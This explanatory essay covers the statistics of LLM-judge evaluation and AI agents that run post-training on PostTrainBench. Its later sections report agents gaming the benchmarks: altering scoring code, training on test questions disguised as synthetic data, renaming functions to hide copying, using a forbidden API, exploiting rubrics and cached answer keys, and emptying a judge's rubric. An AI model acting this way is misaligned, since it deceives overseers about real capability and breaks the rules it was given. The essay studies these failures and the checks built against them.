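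Lee also argues that curated requests make differences easier to detect, because MT-Bench has 1.5 times less variation between prompts than Chatbot Arena. But the median gap between models was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (a win rate of 78.5%, against 82.1% on Chatbot Arena). The two datasets cover different models, so these figures can't show whether Lee is right.

### Reusing the same requests

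If an agent tries 1,000 useless changes on the same 805 requests, the best will appear to beat the old version about 55.7% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the 100 equally good versions above. The log will also look like steady progress, because the $k$th attempt in a random sequence sets a new record with probability $1/k$. After the first attempt, the agent will record six or seven further "improvements" on average.

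*cua-speedrun* (2026) reports on a coding agent that had to choose 32 of 107 computer-use tasks and use them to predict a model's score on the full set. The agent could see its prediction error on six models, and over 34 attempts that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

The simplest defence, scoring the chosen version on fresh requests, adds only $10 in judge's fees, but somebody must collect new requests each time.

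Reusing a validation set sometimes does little harm in practice. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents improve models on eight tasks, including reward modeling. The agents saw their validation scores, in some cases over several hundred attempts, but never the validation examples. Scores on hidden data stayed close to the validation scores on all eight tasks.

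Bertran and colleagues think this is because good training recipes are short. They summarized each recipe in at most 32 tokens and gave it to a new agent that had the training data but no access to validation. The new agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Overfitting appeared when they let agents see the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. In that setup, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

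These tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples, apart from a language modelling task with five million tokens. An agent looking for one-point gains on 805 requests is selecting among much noisier scores.

A reusable holdout limits what the agent can learn from each test. In Bertran and colleagues' version, called a ladder, the agent learns only whether its latest model beat the previous best. Agents did as well on hidden data with this one-bit feedback as with full scores. It also allows a guarantee, because the agent's $j$th improvement can depend on the validation data only through the timing of the first $j$ improvements. With $T$ attempts, there are $N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$ possible timings, and with high probability the measured score is within

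$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

of the true one, where $\delta_j$ is the allowed chance of error. For 50 attempts and up to seven improvements, this gives 2.4 to 4.7 points with 5,000 examples. With AlpacaEval's 805 requests, it would give 6 to 12 points. The guarantee covers the worst case, but it is far too loose to certify a small gain.

Thresholdout, the older method in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), compares a result on data the analyst can see with the result on a hidden set. It returns the visible result unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case it returns the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

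Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply a stricter rule to loops that keep every improvement. Their method, REUSE, reveals to the agent only which candidate, if any, was accepted, and divides a 5% chance of error among all possible sequences of decisions. They tested it on a classification task for 200 rounds, with a small Qwen model proposing up to eight changes per round. Under one common search method, 20.7% of accepted changes did not help on hidden data, while REUSE accepted no such changes.

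But the false acceptances did little damage to the final result. With 2,000 test examples, simply keeping the best-scoring candidate improved accuracy by 7.04 points, and REUSE improved it by 7.02. REUSE mainly gives a more reliable record of which changes helped. REUSE would also be hard to satisfy on a small preference test. Applied to head-to-head verdicts on 805 requests, with half of the error budget for the acceptance test, it would require a win rate of about 56% in the first round and about 64% by round 100, after three acceptances.

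### Noise and bias

More comparisons reduce noise but not bias. If a judge overrates the new version by $B$, the expected squared error of its win rate is

$$B^2 + \frac{0.25}{n}$$

With a bias of 2 points, bias and sampling error are equal at 625 comparisons, which cost about $8 to judge. Beyond that, bias is the larger part of the error, and spending $240 on 19,600 comparisons makes the estimate very precise but doesn't remove the bias.

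A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank two models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 80% agreement can overrate or underrate a model by up to 20 points. If it overrates one model by that much and underrates another, it can reverse a true difference of nearly 40 points. In practice its mistakes will partly cancel, but the agreement rate doesn't show by how much.

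Statistically correcting a judge for a known bias can also make it less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusted judges' verdicts for length and measured how well they then identified the best answers. On a set of summaries where people also preferred longer ones, the share of best answers identified fell from 0.52 to 0.43. The correction helped only where people did not prefer longer answers. Researchers need some human labels to find out which case applies.

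### Correcting many judge verdicts with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses those labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Let $\tilde s$ be the judge's verdict and $s$ the human one, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The judge scores a large set of $N$ comparisons, and both the judge and people score a separate, smaller set of $n$. The estimate of the human win rate is

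$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

Suppose the judge picks the new version in 56% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 500, rated by both the judge and people, the judge picks the new version 57% of the time and people pick it 53%. The judge's rate is 4 points too high on those 500, so subtracting 4 points from 56% gives a corrected win rate of 52%. This estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is, as long as the 500 are a random sample of the same kind of comparison.

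The correction is noisy when the judge and people often disagree. If the judge and people each pick the new version half the time and agree on 80% of comparisons, the variance of $s-\tilde s$ is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the human verdicts alone. The plain method therefore needs 20% fewer human labels than human verdicts alone would for the same precision, assuming there are enough judge verdicts to make their noise negligible.

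A tuned version mixes the plain estimate with the ordinary human average, $\bar s$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \lambda\hat\theta + (1-\lambda)\bar s$$

With the best choice of $\lambda$, the saving is $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time and verdicts are balanced, $\rho$ is 0.6 and the saving is 36%. In the example, $\lambda=0.6$ gives a win rate of 52.4%.

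| Agreement on balanced verdicts | Human labels with the plain version | Human labels with the tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% more | 4% fewer |
| 68% | 27% more | 13% fewer |
| 75% | no change | 25% fewer |
| 80% | 20% fewer | 36% fewer |
| 90% | 60% fewer | 64% fewer |

The 68% row is realistic for arena votes, since *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of about 55,000 human comparisons. At that level of agreement, using the plain version is worse than ignoring the judge. Lushtaku and colleagues found kappas of at most 0.17 on strong models, which would mean a saving of under 3% if they held for balanced verdicts without ties.

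Another family of methods estimates the judge's error rates and works backwards from them, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into the estimate and lets them differ between types of output. In the simplest case, if the judge reports a win rate of $w$, the true rate is

$$\frac{w-f}{t-f}$$

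where $t$ is the share of true wins that the judge calls wins and $f$ is the share of true losses that it calls wins.

With either approach, the human labels must cover the new version's answers. Suppose the judge had $t=0.8$ and $f=0.2$ on the old version. Correcting a reported win rate of 56% with those values gives 60%. But if training has made the new version better at exploiting the judge's errors, so that $f$ is now 0.3, the correct figure is 52%. Using the old labels would then overstate the gain over 50% as 10 points instead of 2.

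### When a judge can save at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that, with randomly chosen human labels and yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method can save more than the tuned version. A judge can therefore save at most $\rho^2$, however many verdicts it supplies.

Their limit concerns judges that are no better than the model under test. Let $b$ be the model's true score, such as the share of questions it answers correctly, and let $A$ be the share of its answers on which the judge's verdict is correct. The theorem is

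$$0.5 \le A \le b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho^2 \le 0.5$$

Such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The condition covers judges whose agreement $A$ is no higher than $b$, which is the agreement a judge would get by marking every answer correct without reading any.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten of the right ones. Its verdicts are 90% correct, but half of its rejections are mistakes. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so people would have to check at least 56% as many answers as they would without the judge.

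Preference tests usually fall outside the theorem because $A$ is greater than $b$, as when agreement $A$ is 80% and the win rate $b$ is 50%. But the saving in that example is still only 36%, and on balanced verdicts it exceeds half only when agreement is above 85.4%. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge and experts as the reference, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving was below half for all six models. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, yes-or-no verdicts saved more than half only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

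A judge that reports probabilities instead of a plain verdict did slightly better in their tests. A more accurate judge also raises the limit on the share of labels that can be saved, to three quarters if it makes half as many mistakes as the model under test. The limit is therefore highest where checking an answer is much easier than writing one, which may not be true of advice or fiction.

Later methods try to learn more from each human vote by choosing which comparisons people see. PP-Rank, by Sargent and colleagues, does this for arenas, where the choice of the next pair depends on earlier votes. Like Arena, it gives more weight to votes on pairs the site rarely picks. It also relies more on the model judge for pairs where the judge predicts votes well. In experiments with simulated data, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53%, in part by favouring cheaper comparisons.

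That figure doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues' limit, which concerns the number of randomly chosen labels, not the total cost. Sargent and colleagues also prove that an arena with an imperfect judge must keep assigning some comparisons at random, or its estimates eventually become unreliable.

### Cheap screening and human audits

A researcher with many candidate changes can use a model judge to discard most of them and pay people to check only those that remain. Suppose one of 1,000 changes raises the win rate to 53% and the others do nothing, and assume for now that the judge's choices match people's preferences.

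| Stage | Comparisons for each candidate | Cost | Chance that the good change passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge screens all 1,000 and keeps the top 100 | 805 | $10,000 | 66% |
| Judge retests those 100 on fresh requests and keeps the best | 5,000 | $6,200 | about 94% |
| Paid raters compare the finalist with the old version | 2,180 | $2,180 | 80% |

The whole process costs about $18,400 at the rates assumed earlier and finds the good change about half the time. Having raters test all 1,000 changes equally carefully would cost $2.18 million. Most misses happen in the first stage, where a 3-point gain is hard to detect. Keeping only the top 20 would save about $5,000 but discard the good change nearly two-thirds of the time.

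The result is much worse if the judge has a bias against the good change. For example, if the change makes answers shorter and the judge underrates it by 3 points, it will look like any useless change and have only a 10% chance of surviving the screen. A human audit of the finalists can't correct this, because people never see the versions the judge rejected. The researcher could also have people compare a random sample of answers from those versions. A few hundred verdicts, pooled across versions, may show what kind of answer the judge undervalues, though they can't identify a small gain in any one version.

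Finalists are the candidates the judge scored highest, so they include the ones it overrates most. The audit therefore needs human verdicts on the finalists themselves and can't rely on a correction estimated from all 1,000 candidates. Prediction-powered inference would cut the 2,180 human verdicts to about 1,400 at 80% agreement between judge and humans, but would barely reduce them at the agreement levels Lushtaku and colleagues found.

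The evidence for the whole scheme is indirect. Lee's two-stage method screens types of request, not candidate models. Sun and colleagues tested protected acceptance in a live loop, but on a classification task with known answers, and they name post-training as a next step. The evidence is strongest for using the human stage to catch gross failures. In Gandhi and colleagues' dialogue study, 100 comparisons per model, or about $100 at the assumed rate, were enough to reveal failures in models that the training judge had rated increasingly highly.

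## AI agents that run post-training themselves

Agents already run post-training experiments from start to finish, and several groups use *PostTrainBench* to measure how well they do it. In the run described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 taught a small model to complete Python functions, which is one of the benchmark's 28 tasks.

### Ten hours on one GPU

Each task pairs one of four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with one of seven tests. The maths tests are AIME 2025 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. HumanEval covers coding, GPQA covers science, and BFCL covers function calling, in which the model has to write a command that another program can run, with every argument exactly right. The other two tests are the creative-writing requests from Arena-Hard v2.0 and 245 of the easier conversations from HealthBench.

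Rank and colleagues give the agent one H100 GPU, ten hours and internet access, but no training data or starter code. The agent may not train on test questions, alter the scoring program or start from any model except the assigned one. A second agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex, then checks the code for violations. If it finds one, the run gets the untrained model's score, so even scores on tests with answer keys depend partly on a model's judgement.

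The GPU time for all 28 tasks costs up to about $840. Model calls add $600 to $750 for Claude Opus 4.6 and under $35 for several OpenAI models. With Opus 4.6, the total is about $55 per trained model. More time would not obviously help, since most agents stopped well before the ten-hour limit and Opus 4.5's results levelled off after about five hours.

In March 2026 the best agent was Opus 4.6, with an average score of 23.2%. The untrained base models averaged 7.5%, and the official assistant versions released by the models' developers averaged 51.1%. These are weighted averages, in which each test's weight is inversely proportional to the gap between its base score and its official score. With $s_i$ for the score on test $i$ and $S$ for the weighted average, it follows that

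$$\frac{S^{\text{agent}}-S^{\text{base}}}{S^{\text{official}}-S^{\text{base}}}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\frac{s_i^{\text{agent}}-s_i^{\text{base}}}{s_i^{\text{official}}-s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

The share of the overall gap that an agent closes is the unweighted average of its shares on the seven tests. Opus 4.6 closes 36% of the overall gap, but its shares on individual tests vary widely. The table also lists the untrained base models' scores when the prompt contains a few worked examples.

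| Test | Scored by | Base | Base with worked examples | Opus 4.6 | Official | Share of gap closed by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | exact answer | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Science (GPQA) | exact answer | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | exact answer | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | model judge | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
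| Coding (HumanEval) | program tests | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | exact answer | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | model judge | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |

Function calling accounts for more than a third of the total progress. On the other six tests, the models Opus 4.6 trained did about as well as untrained models shown a few examples, and they did worse on coding and grade-school maths. Outside function calling, the agent mostly got the models to use abilities they already had, as with the answer format on GPQA.

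Agents beat the official models in three cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where Google's own version scores 67%. An agent also reached 91% with SmolLM3-3B, against 84% for the official release, and another run brought Gemma-3-4B to 33% on GPQA, against 31%. Google and Hugging Face had to build assistants that can also chat, reason and refuse dangerous requests, while the agent only had to raise a single score. These results show that ten hours can be enough to train a narrow skill, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent could make a good general assistant, because nobody tested the function-calling model on anything else.

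### Whether judged tasks are harder to automate

Creative writing is at the bottom of the table, but the results as a whole don't suggest that agents struggle where there is no answer key. HealthBench scores, which come from a judge, moved more than coding scores did, while AIME scores moved almost as little as creative writing even though AIME has exact answers.

The ranking also depends on the scale. A win rate is compressed near zero, because a very weak model has to improve a great deal before it wins even one comparison in ten. Going from 1.3% to 7.8% against the same opponent is worth about 320 points on Arena's scale, and going all the way to the official models' 70.2% is worth about 900. By that measure the agent closed 36% of the gap in creative writing, not 9%. The same conversion, which replaces each score $s$ with $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, can be applied to every test:

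| Test | Share of gap in percentage points | Share of gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 89% | 90% |
| Science | 61% | 72% |
| Health advice (judged) | 28% | 40% |
| Creative writing (judged) | 9% | 36% |
| Competition maths | 12% | 35% |
| Grade-school maths | 31% | 31% |
| Coding | 20% | 28% |

The two judged tests now come slightly ahead of maths and coding. These figures are rough, because they are calculated from averages over four models and some of the base scores are tiny (1.7% on AIME is half a question out of 30). Neither scale is the correct one, so a conclusion that reverses when the scale changes is weak.

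The agents' choice of methods is another reason for caution. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage and with rewards for correct answers. Rank and colleagues found only one attempt at preference optimization across all the runs, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried DPO on creative writing. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average on that test, 10.2%, but GPT-5.4 reached 10.1% without DPO, so the result doesn't show whether DPO helped. The agents had up to ten hours and a working judge but hardly used the methods that researchers developed for this kind of task, so their low scores may reflect their habitual choice of methods more than the difficulty of the task.

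Noise in the judge's verdicts can't have been the main obstacle. With 250 writing requests, a win rate near 8% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the official models were more than 60 points ahead, so an agent could see its progress clearly. Telling a 52% win rate from 50% is difficult, but that problem arises only when a model is already good, and no agent in *PostTrainBench* has yet reached that point on a judged task.

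### How far the scores have moved

Rank and colleagues reported a best agent score of 27.9% in the version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The benchmark's makers released version 1.1, with stronger defences against cheating, in July 2026. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists some of its official results and adds new tests of other agents.

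| Agent | Score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 23.2 | 36% |
| Best agent in the ICML version | 27.9 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (version 1.1) | 28.6 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 (version 1.1) | 32.0 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (version 1.1) | 33.8 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (Gao and colleagues' test) | 36.4 | 66% |
| Official assistant models | 51.1 | 100% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. DeepSeek's agent worked with written guidance from *AutoTrainess* (2026), which turns human experience of planning, data preparation, training and evaluation into reusable instructions for agents. Gao and colleagues also downloaded useful datasets in advance, including some that other agents had found in earlier runs. *AutoTrainess* reports that agents with its guidance consistently outperform a plain command-line agent. The effect may be small for a strong agent, though,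 since GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 in Gao and colleagues' set-up and 27.2 on the official leaderboard.

Rank and colleagues had predicted that an agent could easily reach the 30% range by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought going much further would probably take reinforcement learning, new methods or distillation, in which a small model trains on the answers of a larger, stronger one.

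Some agents now use distillation, with a larger model as the teacher, mostly on the judged tests. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 10 of its 28 runs, six of them on health advice or creative writing. Gao and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 used distillation only on those two tests, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used it. *PostTrainBench* allows distillation as long as the teacher runs on the agent's own machine.

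Distillation can raise a judged score quickly without anyone having found a better way to measure quality. The teacher model's answers already have the tone, structure and detail that the judge scores highly, so the agent only has to collect them and train on them. A company that wants to improve its strongest model has no stronger teacher to copy, so an agent's success with distillation is weak evidence that it could advance the state of the art in writing or advice.

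The table gives results on the separate tests from *TrainExplorer* (2026), another paper on agents that do post-training. It shows the share of the gap that a method called Meta-Train closed when it ran on GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

| Test | SmolLM3-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 110% | 0% |
| Science | 82% | 81% |
| Grade-school maths | 71% | 75% |
| Health advice (judged) | 76% | 20% |
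| Coding | 62% | 50% |
| Creative writing (judged) | 40% | 33% |
| Competition maths | 0% | 0% |

Measured in percentage points, creative writing has gone from 9% of the gap to more than a third. Neither model solved any AIME problems, so as of late 2026, the test on which this agent could not raise scores at all was one with exact answers. On function calling, the same agent's version of SmolLM3-3B beat the official one, but its version of Gemma-3-4B scored exactly the same as the base model, so a single run of an agent is a poor guide to what it can do.

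### Training models to do post-training

Gao and colleagues trained models specifically to run post-training. They built 281 practice tasks from datasets in recent research papers and from an evaluation platform, and had frontier models attempt them. They discarded sessions that showed bad habits, cheating or no measurable improvement, then fine-tuned two open models on the remaining 324.

Fine-tuning raised the larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 13.1 to 30.0 on *PostTrainBench*, slightly above GPT-5.5, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B from 7.7 to 16.5. Much of the improvement was in basic reliability. Before fine-tuning, the larger model completed at least one training run on only 15 of the 28 tasks; afterwards, it did so on all of them. Many of the gains it then made came from simple corrections, such as making sure the model it trained stops writing when its answer is complete.

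Gao and colleagues dropped tasks with a model judge if repeated verdicts on the same answers varied substantially. They also dropped sessions without a measurable gain, which removed most of the hard maths. The resulting agent was weakest on AIME and creative writing. The researchers attribute the first weakness to the missing maths sessions and the second to having no sessions with a larger teacher. Both filters are sensible, since the agent would learn from unreliable scores to repeat changes that did nothing. But they also leave the agent with no practice in working with unreliable scores, which most open-ended post-training involves.

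Gao and colleagues also found that 19% of GPT-5.4's training iterations improved on earlier ones, compared with 49% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's. Much of this difference may be due to how many attempts each agent made. If an improvement means a new best score, the $k$th of several equally good attempts is an improvement with probability $1/k$, so the rate expected by chance falls as an agent makes more attempts. GPT-5.4 made about 21 attempts per task, so chance alone would give 3.6 improvements per task, counting the first attempt as one. That is 102 over the 28 tasks, compared with the 112 it had.

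| Agent | Iterations | Improvements | Improvements expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 586 | 112 (19%) | 102 |
| GPT-5.5 | 522 | 108 (21%) | 99 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 175 | 61 (35%) | 70 |
| GLM-5.2 | 140 | 57 (41%) | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 202 | 98 (49%) | 73 |

The last column assumes that each agent divided its attempts evenly between tasks. Only DeepSeek's total is well above what luck would produce. The agents' overall gains are real, because their final models score far above the base models on the full tests. But the number of improvements doesn't show whether an agent learned from its results or made unrelated attempts and kept the best. Agents that made fewer attempts have higher rates partly because early attempts set records more easily.

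Gao and colleagues describe systems that organize an agent's search for training data as a branching tree. They also describe a benchmark, Agent² RL-Bench, that tests whether agents can build reinforcement learning pipelines within a fixed budget. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained the smaller model Luna from a short, loosely specified prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Sol found training configurations, selected GPUs and ran the post-training script. This is useful work on a commercial model, but it is a smaller achievement than working out which data and rewards would make a better assistant.

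### Broken rules and tailored training data

Early in the project, one agent changed the scoring software to inflate its results, and another downloaded a finished assistant instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues rewrote the instructions and added the automated check. Agents then often restated the rules correctly in their reasoning, but some still broke them. In a later round of tests, the check flagged 23 cases of contamination, meaning test material had entered the training data. Some agents trained on the test questions directly. Others copied questions into their own data files and described them as synthetic, and in one case the agent renamed functions to disguise the copying.

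One violation occurred on the creative-writing test, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max used OpenAI's API to generate training data. It had written after two and a half hours that this wasn't allowed, but did it after several more hours of failed training. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context window.

When Kimi K2.5 was post-training a model for HealthBench, a judged test, it read the evaluation files, extracted the topics and rubric criteria, and wrote training examples to match them. Its instructions prohibited training on the test's questions or answers, which don't include the rubric criteria. Rank and colleagues still count this as contamination, with good reason, because the trained model learns what the judge will look for.

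The tailored data may also have taught the model some good medical practice, since physicians wrote the criteria. But the benchmark's version of HealthBench especially rewards the shortcut, because Rank and colleagues selected conversations with criteria for completeness and no more than two criteria that subtract points. A model can therefore gain a lot by mentioning more things and lose little by getting some of them wrong. The same imbalance harmed the rubric-trained models described earlier.

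Hiding the rubric would stop an agent from copying it, but the agent could still infer the criteria if it can see which answers score well. Opus 4.6 did something similar on function calling, when it looked up which test questions its model had failed and generated training data for those exact failures. Rank and colleagues treat that as contamination too. Yet good researchers also examine failures and choose data to fix them, and Gao and colleagues instruct agents to do so. The difference is whether the agent fixes a general weakness or only the model's answers to particular questions, and the only way to tell is to test the model on new questions.

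Opus 4.6, the best agent in March, was also flagged most often, 12 times in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding shortcuts, but the evidence for this is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and had no violations, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored poorly and had several. Opus 4.6 also had three times as many runs as those two agents, and so more chances to be caught. A flagged run earns only the base score, so the violations did not lift Opus 4.6 to first place unless the check missed some. The result does show that a high rank doesn't guarantee honest methods.

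### Loops that rewrite a judge's instructions

A simpler kind of self-improvement changes the model's prompt and not its weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt-improvement loops on contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. One model proposes a change to the prompt, the system runs again, and the loop keeps the change if the score does not drop.

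An early prototype was meant to bring a model judge's 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to those of human experts. The optimizing model replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, so the software defaulted to a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimization loop therefore adopted the placeholder as its best rubric.

A judge that gives every program the same score can have a lower average error than one that ranks the programs correctly. Suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The lenient judge puts them in the same order as the experts but has an average error of 1. A constant rating of 3 has an average error of 0.5, though it contains no information about the programs. A rank correlation would have exposed the problem, but the loop measured only the error.

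In another case, agents found cached answer keys in their environment and passed 100% of the tests, when their true pass rate was 68%. In a third, a wrong label in the reference data led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules until the prompt matched the error. Wahi also rewrote a judge's rubric over six rounds to improve its agreement with reference ratings. The gains soon levelled off, and the only dependable improvement came from fixing the order in which the judge had to write its output.

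These observations come from one practitioner's systems, with suites of 9 to 100 cases, and Wahi acknowledges their limits. Humans had rated only 15 of the 54 codebases used to test agreement with experts, and a model tuned to imitate those ratings rated the rest. Still, the observations come from loops that ran for months in ordinary use, so they provide evidence that the benchmark results can't. Few of the failures required a sophisticated optimizer. The software around the judge had defects, and a search that keeps whatever scores best will eventually exploit them.

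Wahi's remedy is PROCTOR, a system that limits the judge's authority. One component proposes changes and a different one applies them. Mechanical checks can veto a change that the judge has approved, but the judge can't overrule a mechanical rejection. The test suites also contain a few cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score indicates cheating. These checks would have caught the empty rubric and the cached answers. They help less with a judge that prefers longer or more confident answers, because that flaw leaves no errors in the files for them to detect. Wahi acknowledges that PROCTOR's reviewing model can fail in the same ways as any other judge.

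### Research without a ready-made score

OpenAI includes a shorter version of *PostTrainBench* among its tests of whether models could speed up AI research. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document on the model's abilities and safeguards, OpenAI describes 12 tasks with three base models and a limit of five hours. The four tests are AIME, BFCL, GSM8K and HumanEval. All have answers that a program can check, and both judged tests are gone. The reward runs from 0 for matching the base model to 1 for matching the official one:

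$$r=\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{s^{\text{trial}}-s^{\text{base}}}{s^{\text{official}}-s^{\text{base}}}\right)\right)$$

A trial that breaks the rules scores 0. This is a cleaner measurement, which may matter most to a company watching for fast progress. It also means a high score wouldn't show OpenAI whether the model can improve an assistant's writing or advice. Because the reward is capped at 1, it also can't show whether an agent does better than the human developers.

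There is less evidence about research that has no such score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks. Models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, although that progress is harder to see.
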